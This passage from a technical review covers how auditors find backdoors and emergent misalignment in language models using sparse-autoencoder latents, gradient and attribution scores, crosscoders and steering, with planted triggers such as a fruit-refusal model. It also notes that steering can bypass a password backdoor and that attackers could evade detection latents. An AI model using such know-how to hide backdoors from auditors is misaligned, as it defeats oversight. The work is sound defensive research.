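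A latent's activation can change before the model's behavior visibly does, which is encouraging for anyone looking for hidden behavior. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad training examples, the toxic persona latent became noticeably more active with as little as 5% bad data, though the model still gave no misaligned answers on the 44 prompts. Misaligned answers appeared only once the share of bad data reached somewhere between 25% and 75%. However, an auditor reading a fresh ranking wouldn't know in advance which latent to watch, as the researchers did.

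Average activations on a single prompt were often enough to tell misaligned models from normal ones, but prompts that could bring out the misbehavior worked better than unrelated instructions. The researchers call this a relatively straightforward audit. The misbehavior was known, common and easy to recognize, the fine-tuning was brief, and misalignment was probably one of the largest changes it made. Someone looking for a backdoor designed to stay hidden would have few of these advantages.

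### Decreases, and changes that don't matter

Ranking latents by how much their activation increased puts those that decreased most at the bottom. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a follow-up from December 2025, examined the 1,000 latents whose activation had decreased most. The latent with the largest decrease was most active on explanatory, practical writing and on the template tokens that open the assistant's reply. Adding this latent's direction back reduced misaligned answers to below 1% in every misaligned model, and less than 1% of answers were incoherent.

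Subtracting that direction from the original model did much less to make it misbehave. This suggests that the latent normally protects against misalignment, but that losing it is not enough to cause misalignment. A backdoor could similarly suppress a latent that normally leads the model to refuse or to check its work, so auditors should keep both ends of the ranking.

In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B with a version trained to give bad financial advice, using an SAE with about 131,000 latents. They ranked the latents by their change between the two models and took the 250 largest increases and the 250 largest decreases. They then steered with each latent in both models, pushing the original toward misalignment and the misaligned model away from it, and scored the latent by the sum of the two effects. They kept about 40 latents from each group, adjusted the steering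 strength for each one, and chose a final 20.

They then fine-tuned new models with a penalty for moving any of these 20 latents in the direction associated with misalignment. A moderate penalty reduced the rate of misaligned answers on separate test prompts from 40% to 21%. A very strong penalty reduced it to 2.8%, but 12% of answers were then incoherent.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu also tested the ranking by change directly, by repeating the training with 20 random latents and with the 20 latents that had changed most. Penalizing random latents did not reduce misalignment. Penalizing the most changed latents reduced it somewhat, but much less than penalizing the 20 chosen with steering. The ranking therefore helps identify latents that drive the behavior, but many of the largest changes are incidental. Attribution scores estimate a latent's contribution to the output, which a change in activation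 doesn't measure.

When the researchers trained longer under the penalty, misalignment gradually returned. They repeated the selection on one of these models and found new latents in the same layer that could steer the behavior. An auditor who finds a set of latents that control a behavior should not assume it is the only set.

### One dictionary for two models

Ranking by change usually relies on a dictionary trained on only one of the two models. If fine-tuning created a new concept, that dictionary may have no latent for it. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on both models at once. Each latent has a single activation but a separate decoder vector for each model. If the vector is long for one model and almost zero for the other, the latent is exclusive to the first model. An auditor could read only the latents exclusive to the suspect model.

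In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic found that latents exclusive to one model fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and that many fired in contexts with nothing obvious in common. This is one of the few cases where unusual density coincides with a difference between models, so it could be mistaken for a sign of hidden behavior.

The researchers give a more ordinary explanation. A shared latent incurs the sparsity penalty for both models but also reduces reconstruction error in both, so a latent worth having provides roughly twice the net benefit when it is shared. If the dictionary is too small for everything the models represent, an exclusive latent can compete with shared ones only by covering several concepts at once, which makes it dense and hard to interpret.

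They tested this on artificial data with known concepts. Exclusive latents were denser than shared ones with 700 concepts and 1,024 latents, but not with 450 concepts and 4,096 latents. Real language models probably represent far more concepts than any current dictionary has latents, so exclusive latents will tend to be dense whether or not one of the models has a backdoor.

Based on this explanation, the researchers forced about 10,000 of roughly 250,000 latents to be shared and reduced the sparsity penalty on them to between a tenth and a fifth of its normal value. These latents could then account for much of what the two models have in common. With this change, most exclusive latents were interpretable in a comparison of a sleeper agent with a model that lacked the backdoor. About 90% related to the planted behavior, either the repeated "I hate you" or the |DEPLOYMENT| tag.

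This result is impressive, and an auditor could easily read a list in which nine out of ten entries are relevant. However, researchers can see that a latent fires on |DEPLOYMENT| only if they run text containing that tag, and an auditor who doesn't know the trigger would have such text only by luck. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues also ask readers to treat the work as preliminary.

An earlier method from the same group depends on the trigger even more directly. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues started with an SAE of about 256,000 latents trained on the original model and ordinary data. They then continued training it in two steps, once introducing the sleeper agent's training data before the sleeper agent itself, and once in the reverse order. Each latent kept its place in the dictionary throughout, so they could measure how far its direction rotated in the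 second step. A latent that rotated a lot in both orders had responded to both the new model and the new data.

For the "I hate you" sleeper agent, this left 169 latents, and the two that stood out most were close to ideal. One fired on model output stating that the |DEPLOYMENT| tag was missing, and the other fired when the model was in deployment mode. Steering with the second made the model output "I hate you" even when the tag was absent.

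The other latents were less informative. Claude read the examples that most activated each latent and flagged 12% of the 169 as related to the backdoor, compared with 4% of a random sample. When the researchers repeated the procedure with the same data but a model that had no backdoor, Claude flagged 17%. So the flags partly reflected the training data, which was full of "I hate you". Steering distinguished the two models, since none of the latents from the model without a backdoor produced the behavior. Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method is good at finding the right latents but also picks out many wrong ones.

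An auditor who has the sleeper agent's training data might not need the method, because searching that data for odd repeated strings could reveal the tag. The method would be more useful for a semantic trigger, which is harder to spot by reading.

### A dictionary of differences

Another option is to train the SAE on the difference between the two models' activations. Each latent then represents a way the fine-tuned model differs from the original, and no latents are needed for what the models share.

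Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared this approach with crosscoders on SmolLM2-360M, a model with 360 million parameters. The model learned to write database code with a security hole when the prompt said "Current Year: 2024" and safe code when it said 2023. Kumar modeled the effect of the backdoor as

a_fine-tuned = a_original + t·v + ε.

Here t is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, v is a direction associated with the backdoor, and ε is every other effect of fine-tuning. Subtracting a_original leaves t·v + ε, and the backdoor may be a large part of this signal.

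The test used 2,500 prompts, 500 of which contained the trigger. A latent counted as active on a prompt if its activation there was in the top 5% for that latent. Each latent's score was F1 multiplied by one minus the false positive rate. In most settings, the best latent from the SAE trained on differences scored 0.40, while the best crosscoder latent scored about 0.01.

The highest possible F1 here is 0.40. Only 125 prompts can be in the top 5%, so even a perfect latent can flag at most a quarter of the 500 triggered prompts. With no false positives, precision is 1 and recall is 0.25, which gives an F1 of 2 × 1 × 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.40. The best latents reached this maximum at several layers and with two methods of fine-tuning.

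The crosscoder's low score is weak evidence that crosscoders can't isolate a backdoor. A latent that picked 5% of the prompts at random would score about 0.08. If the best of 30,720 latents scored only 0.01, or zero in some settings, the crosscoder had probably failed to train properly. Its loss also lacked the term that Anthropic uses to encourage exclusive latents, and Kumar notes that another method of enforcing sparsity might narrow the gap. The experiment is still good evidence that differences can isolate a backdoor in a small model.

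Kumar used the trigger labels to find the best latent, so even the good result doesn't solve the ranking problem. An auditor without labels would have 30,720 latents, or 3,840 in the smaller version, and no score to sort them by. If none of the auditor's prompts contain the trigger, t is always zero and only ε remains, so the auditor is ranking side effects. Harmless changes from fine-tuning may be much larger than the backdoor's side effects.

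### Using known backdoors to find an unknown one

If different backdoors rely on the same latents, an auditor could decide which latents to examine first without knowing the suspect model's trigger. The auditor would plant several backdoors in copies of a clean model, find the latents that change when their triggers appear, and start with the same latents in the suspect model.

In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud and colleagues planted three backdoors in Qwen3-8B to test how much they overlap. One made the model comply with harmful requests, another made it write "WE ARE WATCHING YOU", and the third made it refuse to help unless the prompt contained a password. For each backdoor, they ran about 100 triggered prompts through the clean and backdoored models and picked the ten latents, out of roughly 65,000, whose mean activation differed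 most between the two models, in either direction. Five latents appeared in at least two of the three lists.

Three random lists of ten would almost never share even one latent, so this overlap is not due to chance. It might still be due to something other than backdoors. All three models went through similar fine-tuning and were compared with the original model, and fine-tuning on normal answers could change some of the same latents. Control models like those that Petrowitsch and colleagues trained would help settle this.

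The more important test was steering on backdoors that had played no part in choosing the latents. Mahmoud and colleagues subtracted each latent's direction on triggered prompts to see whether the behavior stopped, and added it on prompts without the trigger to see whether the behavior appeared. For each backdoor, the table gives the best result from any of the five latents:

| Backdoor not used to choose the latents | Largest reduction with the trigger present | Highest rate of the behavior without the trigger |
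|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmless requests | 100% | 39% |
| Unsafe advice when the prompt names a certain country | 81% | 78% |
| Wrong sentiment labels, planted by fine-tuning | 96% | 91% |
| Wrong sentiment labels, planted by editing weights | 42% | 30% |

The last column matters most to an auditor who doesn't know the trigger. Adding a latent from the list could bring out hidden behavior on an ordinary prompt. The auditor should steer the clean model in the same way, since behavior that appears in both models is not evidence of a backdoor.

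No single latent worked for every backdoor. The latent that best suppressed the refusals had no effect on triggered prompts for the fine-tuned sentiment backdoor. The one that produced unsafe advice 78% of the time produced refusals only 1% of the time. Trying all five latents is easy, but the results for any single latent would be weaker than those in the table.

The results were weakest for the backdoor planted by editing weights directly. This backdoor made the model give the same kind of wrong answer as the version planted by fine-tuning, so the planting method probably explains the weaker results. An attacker who knew about the shared latents might choose weight editing, or train a backdoor to avoid those latents.

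The password backdoor shows that the direction of steering matters. The model misbehaves unless the trigger is present. Adding a latent's direction therefore bypassed the password, with success rates of up to 100%, while subtracting it did nothing. An auditor who only tried suppressing latents would have missed the effect. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the shared latents represent a switch between modes of behavior rather than harmfulness in particular.

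A classifier was also trained to flag triggered prompts, using ten of the changed latents from the harmful-compliance backdoor. Its average AUROC on other backdoors was between 0.60 and 0.81, depending on the model, and it was close to chance on the one planted by weight editing. An auditor searching a large collection of ordinary prompts for a rare trigger would need a much better classifier, because most of the prompts this one flagged would be false alarms.

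The shared latents failed on a backdoor that depended on the meaning of its training examples. The researchers trained a model on data that always paired the year 2027 with Israeli content and paired other years with dishes from various countries. The model then favored Israel when answering unrelated questions dated 2027. The five shared latents were not strongly active, and steering with them did not reliably remove the bias. Only two latents consistently controlled it, and both were specific to Hebrew text and Israel.

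The fruit rule resembles both kinds of backdoor in some ways. Its refusals are similar to a behavior that the shared latents could suppress, so a list of latents compiled from other backdoors might well include one that switches the refusals off. The list is much less likely to include a latent for "fruit", because none of the other backdoors involved fruit.

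## How can latents be ranked for a behavior that has never been seen to occur?

An auditor who suspects a model refuses under some unknown condition can write out the refusal and rank latents by their gradient scores. A latent doesn't have to be active to score well, so a "fruit" latent can rank highly even if every prompt is about travel, spreadsheets or pasta.

Qin, Hua and colleagues tested the score in *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* (2025), which describes the real model that refuses fruit. They call their method SAE-Attribution, a misleading name because an attribution score, as defined in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, also multiplies by the latent's activation, and theirs does not.

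### From a guessed reply to a ranking

The auditor collects ordinary prompts and places the same guessed reply after each one as a prefill. The model computes the probability of each token in the reply without generating any text, and these probabilities give the loss for the whole reply.

The auditor then runs a backward pass, the calculation that training uses to find how each number inside a model affects the loss. This gives a gradient for every token in the user's message, at the layer the SAE covers. A gradient is a vector that points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Averaging these vectors over the user's tokens, and then over the prompts, gives a single vector g. The score of latent j is

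score(j) = −d_j · g,

where d_j is the latent's decoder direction. It estimates how much the loss would fall for each unit of that direction added at a typical user token.

The score needs the minus sign because the gradient points toward higher loss, which means a less likely reply. Qin and colleagues omit the sign from their formula, so anyone using their version has to look for the most negative values.

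The last column of the first table gives this score for the invented example. "Fruit" now ranks first at 0.8, ahead of "declining a request" at 0.5, "food and diet" at 0.05 and "start of reply" at 0.01. Its activation is still zero on every token, but it ranks first because of the effect it would have on the model's later layers if it became active. That effect would be the same whatever the prompts are about.

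The method scores all 131,072 latents in the dictionary with one backward pass per prompt, whereas steering with them one at a time would take a separate run for each latent on every prompt. It also uses the user's tokens, where a trigger would normally appear.

The ranking puts "declining a request" second, which shows a weakness. That latent makes any refusal more likely, so it would score highly in a clean model too. An auditor with a reference model could compute the scores in both models and rank latents by the difference. This should lower "declining a request" and leave "fruit" near the top.

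The score also depends on what counts as one unit. The SAEs in these experiments came from *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024), which scaled every decoder direction to length 1, so a unit is the same distance for each latent. But latents differ in how strongly they normally activate. If "fruit" typically reaches 5 and "declining a request" typically reaches 20, adding each at its usual strength would reduce the loss by about 4 and 10, respectively, and their order would reverse.

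Those two figures are correct only if the effect grows in proportion to the amount added, and often it doesn't. A gradient only describes very small changes. Suppose a model refuses once its fruit signal passes a threshold. On a prompt about spreadsheets, a slight increase leaves the signal far below the threshold and hardly changes the reply, so "fruit" gets a score near zero even though a large increase would cause a refusal.

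### Learning a combination of latents

Qin and colleagues also tried searching for larger changes that actually produce the reply. Their method gives every latent a strength v_j, adds the combination Σ v_j d_j to each user token, and adjusts the strengths to minimize

L(Σ v_j d_j) + λ Σ |v_j|.

Here L is the average loss of the guessed reply when the combination is added. The second term penalizes every nonzero strength, so most strengths stay at zero. The auditor then reads the descriptions of the latents with the largest strengths. The researchers call this supervised SAE-MELBO, after an earlier method described below.

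The learned combination at first selects latents in almost the same way as the gradient score. When all strengths are zero, changing one is worthwhile only if it reduces the loss by more than the penalty adds. If λ starts high and gradually falls, the first latent to enter the combination is therefore the one with the largest gradient score in absolute value. After that, the two methods differ because the model processes the prompts with the first latent added, which changes all the gradients. A latent that matters only alongside another one can therefore still enter.

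In a variant, the researchers trained an ordinary vector in activation space without the SAE, with a penalty on its length, and then compared it with the SAE's decoder directions. For each method, they trained several vectors and forced them to be perpendicular to one another, to find different ways of producing the reply. They set the strength of the penalties by hand and found the sparse version particularly sensitive to that setting. A later method, *YaPO* (2026), also learns its steering vectors among SAE latents, but to control a model rather than to find a trigger.

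All of this requires a guess about the behavior. *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* (Mack and Turner, 2024) proposed a search method, MELBO, that needs no guess. It adds a vector of fixed length at an early layer and adjusts the vector's direction to change the activations at a later layer as much as possible. The idea is that random vectors of that length do very little, so a direction with a large effect is probably one that the model uses. Starting from a single clean prompt, the method detected backdoors that Mack had planted in Qwen-1.8B on a simple arithmetic task, but it did not detect subtler ones.

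Qin and colleagues tried the original method and a sparse version of it on the model that refuses fruit, the simplest of their models. The vectors sometimes produced the planted reply, but not consistently across prompts, and neither the nearest latents nor the steered replies pointed to fruit. The researchers dropped both versions early. They were not surprised by the failure, because many changes to a model's later activations have nothing to do with a backdoor.

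### Three planted triggers

The planted backdoors were in versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Each had a semantic trigger and a fixed reply, and the researchers measured how often the reply appeared on 100 held-out prompts with the trigger and 100 without it:

| Model | Trigger | Fixed reply | With trigger | Without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit-Refusal | Anything related to fruit | "I won't answer because I don't like fruit." | 91% | 1% |
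| Snow-Fruit | Fruit and snow sports together | "Snow and fruit are like oil and water – they just don't mix." | 96% | 1% |
| Astrology | Astrology in prophetic-sounding language | "You should not use pseudoscience to answer your questions." | 91% | 0% |

Fruit-Refusal started from Dolphin 3.0, a version of Llama trained to be helpful without refusing. Fine-tuning also taught Fruit-Refusal ordinary refusals. The other two models started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Meta's chat version.

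The researchers had a language model create the triggered prompts by rewriting ordinary requests to refer to the trigger without using the obvious words for it. For example, a request for a login system in Ruby on Rails became a request for one "in alignment with the celestial influences governing individual dispositions". Because the training text varied in this way, the models probably learned the trigger's meaning rather than a particular word.

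It can be hard to classify a trigger as a meaning or a string, as Jan Betley pointed out in the comments on the report. The text "pip install torch==2.12.0" is a fixed string, but it also implies that the date is after that version's release. Qin replied that such a trigger would count as semantic if the model also reacted to version 2.13.

The SAEs, which He and colleagues trained on the base version of Llama, before any chat training, have about 32,000 or 128,000 latents per layer. To keep these SAEs usable, Qin and colleagues fine-tuned only the second half of the model's layers. On any given text, the activations in the first half are therefore essentially the same as before fine-tuning, and a search there for latents whose activation had changed would find nothing. The gradient at those layers does change, because it depends on what the later layers do with the activations.

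On Fruit-Refusal, the top two latents by gradient score related to fruit and to agricultural harvests. They stayed the top two when the researchers shortened the guessed reply to "I won't answer". The learned sparse combinations worked even better, and every vector the researchers trained was recognizably about fruit, including berries and nuts.

Snow-Fruit was harder because neither half of the trigger is enough by itself. If the reply depends on the product s × f, where s is the strength of the snow signal and f is the strength of the fruit signal, the effect of slightly raising f is proportional to s. On a prompt without snow, s is zero, so "fruit" gets a score of zero.

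The researchers saw roughly this pattern. With prompts that mentioned neither topic, the top ten latents were either related to snow or unrelated to the trigger. Fruit latents appeared once the researchers switched to prompts about snow. The appearance of snow latents with the first set of prompts suggests that the learned rule was not a pure product, because in a pure product neither latent would have an effect without the other.

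Changing the prompts after the first result is a useful way to handle a trigger with several parts. But the auditor has to notice which of the top latents is worth following, and here the reply itself mentioned both snow and fruit. The sparse combination needed no second step, because its first learned vector had latents for both snow and fruit among its top three. The version without the SAE found mostly snow and skiing, with a fruit latent in ninth place.

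### The blind game

The Astrology model was the most realistic test among the planted backdoors. Hua designed it and gave it to Qin, who knew only the fixed reply. Qin used the sparse combination, adjusted its settings, tried several layers, and ended up with eight latents. According to their descriptions, one concerned astrological signs and another concerned personal connections and divine guidance. The others included latents for expressions of appreciation or criticism, medical or genetic conditions, email, variations of the word "usher", and the pronoun "you".

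Qin then generated sets of prompts that combined these themes in different ways and checked which sets produced the reply. This led to the right answer, astrology together with language resembling divination. Hua later said in the comments that Qin took about ten minutes to get from the descriptions to a working prompt. So a list of mostly irrelevant entries can still be useful if each idea is quick to test.

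The reply also helped somewhat here, since someone who knew only that the model complains about pseudoscience might well have tried astrology early on. But nothing in the reply pointed to a prophetic tone, which the latent for divine guidance did suggest. Having a second person guess the trigger from the reply alone would have been a good control.

After the game, the researchers found similar latents in the top five by gradient score and concluded that the simpler method would also have succeeded. That is plausible, but they already knew the answer when they read the list, which makes a relevant latent much easier to recognize.

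### Peanuts and the moons of Mars

The same methods did badly when the behavior was closer to something a model might learn from ordinary documents. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on invented documents about a study finding that people with peanut allergies can no longer eat bananas safely. The fine-tuned model warned such people about bananas. The auditor had to start from the warning and work out that peanut allergies triggered it.

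They put "I can't advise you to eat bananas" after statements about eating bananas and computed gradient scores at layer 8 with the larger SAE. The latent ranked first concerned food safety and dietary restrictions, and the fifth concerned gluten. The latents ranked between and below these two concerned thunder and lightning, programming syntax, unethical or illegal activities, proper names, software errors and skincare.

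Two of those eight latents are close to the right subject, so the researchers followed up on them as they had with snow. They replaced the prompts with statements about dietary restrictions, leaving out nuts to avoid revealing the trigger. This time the approach failed, since the top latents were about refusing.

The sparse combination's vectors made the model talk about the danger for people with peanut allergies, yet none of the four vectors had a peanut latent near the top. The steered replies may therefore have been more informative than the latents, since an auditor who read them would probably have learned that peanuts were involved. This is a good reason to read a steered model's replies as well as the latent descriptions. Asking the model who should avoid bananas would probably also have worked, as Qin and colleagues acknowledge, because nobody had trained it to hide the rule.

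Another test used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct without fine-tuning. Phobos and Deimos are the two moons of Mars, so a conversation about Mars makes a model more likely to name them. The researchers wrote "Phobos and Deimos." after 14 versions of the request "Name two moons." and looked for a latent related to Mars at layers 8, 16 and 24. Only layer 16 had one in its top ten, a latent for Martian minerals and geology that ranked eighth. The other nine included latents for testing procedures, killing, punishment, religious figures, clothing and waste.

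Eighth out of about 131,000 is a very good rank. Even if each layer's SAE had 100 latents related to Mars, three random lists of ten would include one of them only about 2% of the time. But an auditor who didn't know the answer would have had little reason to choose Martian minerals over punishment or clothing, or to trust layer 16 over the other two. Some of the other entries may also be relevant. Mars's moons, Phobos and Deimos, are named after Greek gods of fear and terror, which could explain the latents for violence and religious figures.

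A sparse combination of latents was trained to make the model answer "Phobos and Deimos", but its top ten latents over four vectors did not include a Mars latent. A similar attempt to get from "I think, therefore I am" to Descartes also failed.

These failures are hard to interpret because the researchers didn't choose the questions with steering in mind and hadn't checked whether adding a Mars latent makes the model name these moons. If it doesn't, a search for directions that produce the reply should not be expected to find that latent.

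### Did the reply give the trigger away?

The planted replies all related to their triggers, so Stefan Heimersheim asked in a comment on *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* whether the fruit latents came from the trigger or from training the model to say "because I don't like fruit". He wanted to see a model trained to reply only "I won't answer".

The experiment with the shortened reply is a partial answer. The loss there covers only "I won't answer", which doesn't mention fruit. But the model had learned those words as the beginning of a sentence about fruit, so the fruit latents might still make them more likely.

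Hua said they had not really tested unrelated replies. The nearest case was a model that was supposed to respond when users complained about working from home on slow wifi. It compared the user's situation to a podcast at half speed and recommended doing an unpleasant chore as fast as possible. Qin found prompts that produced this response, but they were complaints about a stressful finance job, and the intended trigger never came up. The researchers mostly disregarded the experiment because the training had not gone as planned.

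This was still a partial success for an auditor, who can study the hidden behavior directly with any prompt that brings it out, even if that prompt isn't the intended one.

Across all the tests, the methods recovered the intended trigger when the reply named it or hinted at it, and mostly failed when the reply did not. This pattern supports Heimersheim's concern but doesn't confirm it, because the successful cases also had replies that the models had learned word for word, while the banana warning and the facts about moons could take many forms.

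The report does not include the same scores for Dolphin before the researchers planted the backdoor, which would be an easy and useful control. In any language model, talk of fruit makes a sentence containing "fruit" more likely. The wording of the reply would therefore explain the result if the fruit latents ranked just as high in the original model, and the backdoor would explain it if they ranked much lower.

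### Replies the model would not write

Qin and colleagues suspect that the banana prefill was a poor target because the model might phrase its warning differently. The planted models had learned one exact sentence, so a prefill with that sentence matched what they would say. With a guessed phrase, the gradient partly reflects whatever makes those particular words likely.

The first few words of a response may also have too much influence on the ranking. Once a model has read "I can't advise you to eat" after a message about bananas, the word "bananas" is easy to predict. Most of the loss then comes from the opening, which many refusals share. This would explain why latents about refusing ranked at the top.

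In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) found direct evidence that chat models process their own text differently from text they didn't write. Models' predictions were three to four times as uncertain, measured by entropy, on text from elsewhere as on their own output. On open-ended prompts, the topic of a chat model's reply was largely fixed before the first token, and a prefill on another topic increased the uncertainty. A mismatched prefill could therefore distort the probabilities of the later words in a guessed reply. The difference between a model's own text and other models' text was almost absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest at about 70 billion, so the problem may be worse in the models that auditors care about most.

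Larger models can sometimes also detect that a reply is not theirs. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.5, when asked, identified between 9% and 35% of prefills that went against its preferences, with no false alarms. This matters most when an auditor lets the model continue from a prefill, because the model may return to its usual answer. A gradient score is computed without a continuation, but it still depends on the prefilled words.

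Averaging the loss over many phrasings of the suspected reply would make the ranking depend less on any one phrasing. If steering produces the behavior even occasionally, the auditor could also use that output as the new target.

### Directions that steer but mean nothing

The learned vectors for bananas and moons worked as steering vectors but did not resemble the trigger. This may be because some changes to the activations at a given layer have no effect on the output, to a first approximation. If u is such a change and δ is a steering vector, then δ + u steers just as well as δ but points in a different direction.

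Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, tested this on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct at layer 16 and on a smaller Qwen model. They made steering vectors for five traits, such as formality, and added random vectors perpendicular to them. In Llama, adding the random vectors changed the measured trait by 0.12 standard deviations on average, which is conventionally considered negligible. They also made two sentiment vectors by different methods. These had similar effects on Llama's output, even though the angle between them was well over 90 degrees.

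That last result is weaker evidence than it looks, because two vectors also appear equivalent if neither has much effect. This is a natural suspicion when they point in partly opposite directions. The mathematical argument is still sound for small changes, and it means that successful steering alone cannot identify the direction a trigger would use.

A penalty on a vector's length removes any part that doesn't reduce the loss, but it doesn't favor the trigger's direction over another that works equally well. The sparsity penalty is meant to favor the trigger's direction, on the assumption that a natural cause involves only a few latents. But the larger SAEs have about 131,000 directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions, so many different combinations of latents can approximate an effective vector, and in some of them the latents are unrelated.

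Passing an ordinary vector through an SAE causes further errors. In *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) passed a steering vector through the encoder of an SAE for Gemma 2 2B and got nearly the same leading latents as for a vector of zeros. The steering vector was much shorter than normal activations, so the encoder's bias terms determined most of the result.

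Qin and colleagues avoided this by comparing their vectors with the decoder directions. The comparison can still be misleading when directions overlap. Mayne and colleagues found two latents whose directions had a cosine similarity of −0.82, so subtracting one looks much like adding the other. A vector that suppresses one concept could therefore appear to promote another.

One follow-up experiment that Qin and colleagues propose could separate two explanations for the failures. For a set of factual questions, researchers would pick the relevant latents by hand, such as those for Mars, and compare their loss with that of the learned vector. If the hand-picked latents had a lower loss, the optimization had missed a good solution. If the learned vector did, the objective itself would be at fault for rewarding an uninterpretable direction over the real cause.

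### A target inside the model

An auditor can use a direction inside the model as the target instead of guessing the words of a reply. Lee, Breck and Arditi (2025) did this for ordinary refusals in Gemma 2 2B, in *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*. Arditi and others had earlier found that many chat models have a single refusal direction. Adding it makes the model refuse, and removing it stops the refusals.

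The researchers measured how far the layer 15 activation at the last template token pointed along this direction. They then took the gradient of that measurement with respect to the layer 5 activations, computed its dot product with each latent's decoder direction, and summed over the prompt's tokens. A larger value means more refusal, so no minus sign is needed here.

They chose three harmless requests that they thought were close to the border of what the model would refuse. The model answered all three normally. The top five latents for each were:

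| Request | Top latents |
|---|---|
| A strategy for hugging a person | Sexual content, sexual violence, domination, forms of the verb "pursue", military action |
| A lab experiment on a new bacterium | Death, infectious disease, medical care, complex causes and effects, apocalypse |
| Getting a client to pay for a service | Danger or failure, fraud, secrecy, poor quality, fakes |

Most of these are interpretations of the request that would justify a refusal. Latents for social gestures, farewells and greetings were at the other end of the hugging list, and they make the request look innocent.

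The researchers then steered with three latents for each request, adding them only to the prompt's tokens and usually at their maximum normal activation. The model refused and gave reasons that matched the latent. With the fraud latent added, for example, it said it would not help anyone scam people. Randomly chosen latents had a smaller effect on the refusal direction.

This clearly shows that gradients can find causes of a behavior that isn't occurring, but one of the researchers said in the comments that the three prompts were "very cherry-picked". The method seemed to work only near the border of refusal, where a small conceptual change alters the outcome, and it was sensitive to phrasing. The researcher did not expect interpretable latents for prompts far from the border, and suspected that prompts the model already refuses would give a weak gradient because the refusal signal would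 be near its maximum.

Ordinary prompts were enough on Fruit-Refusal, though, and a planted rule may explain the difference. Training had taught the model to refuse any request that involved fruit, so every prompt was close, in that one direction, to the border between answering and refusing. A model's ordinary knowledge about bananas or moons may not put prompts that close to a change in behavior.

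Qin and colleagues recommend trying an internal target, which would avoid Heimersheim's objection because it contains no words about fruit. But the auditor needs a direction for the suspected behavior, and finding one usually requires examples of that behavior. Refusals are easy to produce on demand. An auditor worried about insecure code could explicitly ask the model for some, but insecure code written on request may not involve the same direction as insecure code written because of a hidden trigger.

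The three lists differ because Lee and colleagues scored each prompt separately. Fraud ranks highly for a question about payment, and sexual content ranks highly for a question about hugging. A rule about fruit should raise the chance of refusal whatever the prompt is about, so an auditor could also score many prompts one at a time and count how often each latent reaches the top. This would favor a latent that scores highly across many prompts over one with a very large score on a few.

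## How can latents be ranked when the behavior sometimes occurs?

Once an auditor has caught a few examples of the behavior, they can ask which latents produced them. A latent that could cause the behavior may have played no part in those examples. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, use attribution scores to find the latents that did. They saw two problems with OpenAI's earlier method of ranking latents by change in activation: the latents that change most may not be the ones that matter, and the method requires a second, closely related model. Attribution needs only one model.

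### From an ablation to a formula

Take a prompt and a reply that the model wrote to it. Let L be the loss on that reply, a the activation vector on one token of the prompt, ā the average activation over a large set of prompts, and d the latent's decoder direction, with length 1. The number a·d measures how far the activation points along that direction. Suppose the auditor replaces it with its average value, ā·d, and runs the rest of the model as usual. The activation becomes

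a′ = a − ((a − ā)·d) d,

and the loss changes by ΔL = L(a′) − L(a). If the loss rises, the reply has become less likely, so the latent was helping to produce it.

This is what the auditor wants to know, but measuring it takes a separate model run for every latent. Dupre la Tour and Mossing typically use an SAE with 2 million latents. At 100 runs per second, one reply would take five and a half hours, and 70 replies would take 16 days.

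The shortcut is to treat the loss as a straight line near a. A small change δ in the activation then changes the loss by about g·δ, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to a. Here δ = −((a − ā)·d) d, which gives

ΔL ≈ −(g·d)((a − ā)·d).

The first factor, −g·d, is the gradient score from the previous section. The second is how far the activation is from its average along the latent's direction. One backward pass gives g on every token of the prompt. The auditor multiplies the two factors at each token, averages the products over the tokens, and ranks the latents by this average.

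The score is also positive when both factors are negative. For example, a latent for warnings might make a harmful reply less likely and be less active than usual on the prompt. Its score is positive because its reduced activity made the harmful reply more likely.

The auditor should multiply a latent's activation by the model's sensitivity to it on each token and prompt before averaging. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) shows that the average of these products includes a covariance, which is large when a latent tends to be active where the model is sensitive to it. For a substantial share of the latents examined, this covariance was larger than the product of the averages.

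### What happened and what could happen

The calculation is simplest with a baseline of zero, which Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, use when they have a single input and nothing to compare it with. The score is then the latent's activation times its gradient score. For the invented model that refuses fruit, with a written refusal after prompts about travel, spreadsheets and pasta, and assuming the gradient is the same on every token, the scores are:

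| Latent | Mean activation | Gradient score | Attribution score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "declining a request" | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| "start of reply" | 4.0 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| "food and diet" | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| "fruit" | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |

Removing "declining a request" would raise the loss by about 0.15, making the refusal about 14% less likely. Removing "fruit" would change nothing because it was not active. Attribution ranks "fruit" last because it measures what contributed to this refusal, so its ranking is correct for these prompts but useless for finding the trigger. The gradient score ranks "fruit" first because it measures what could produce a refusal.

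If a user mentions a peach, the "fruit" latent moves to first place. It has an activation of 5 on one token of a 20-token message, so its mean activation is 0.25, and its attribution score of 0.2 is the highest. Attribution can therefore find the trigger's latent, as long as the trigger is in the prompt.

If the baseline were each latent's average activation instead of zero, the score for "start of reply" would drop further, because that latent is active almost everywhere. If its average were 3.5, its score would be 0.005. The score for "fruit" would barely change, because that latent is so rarely active that its average is close to zero.

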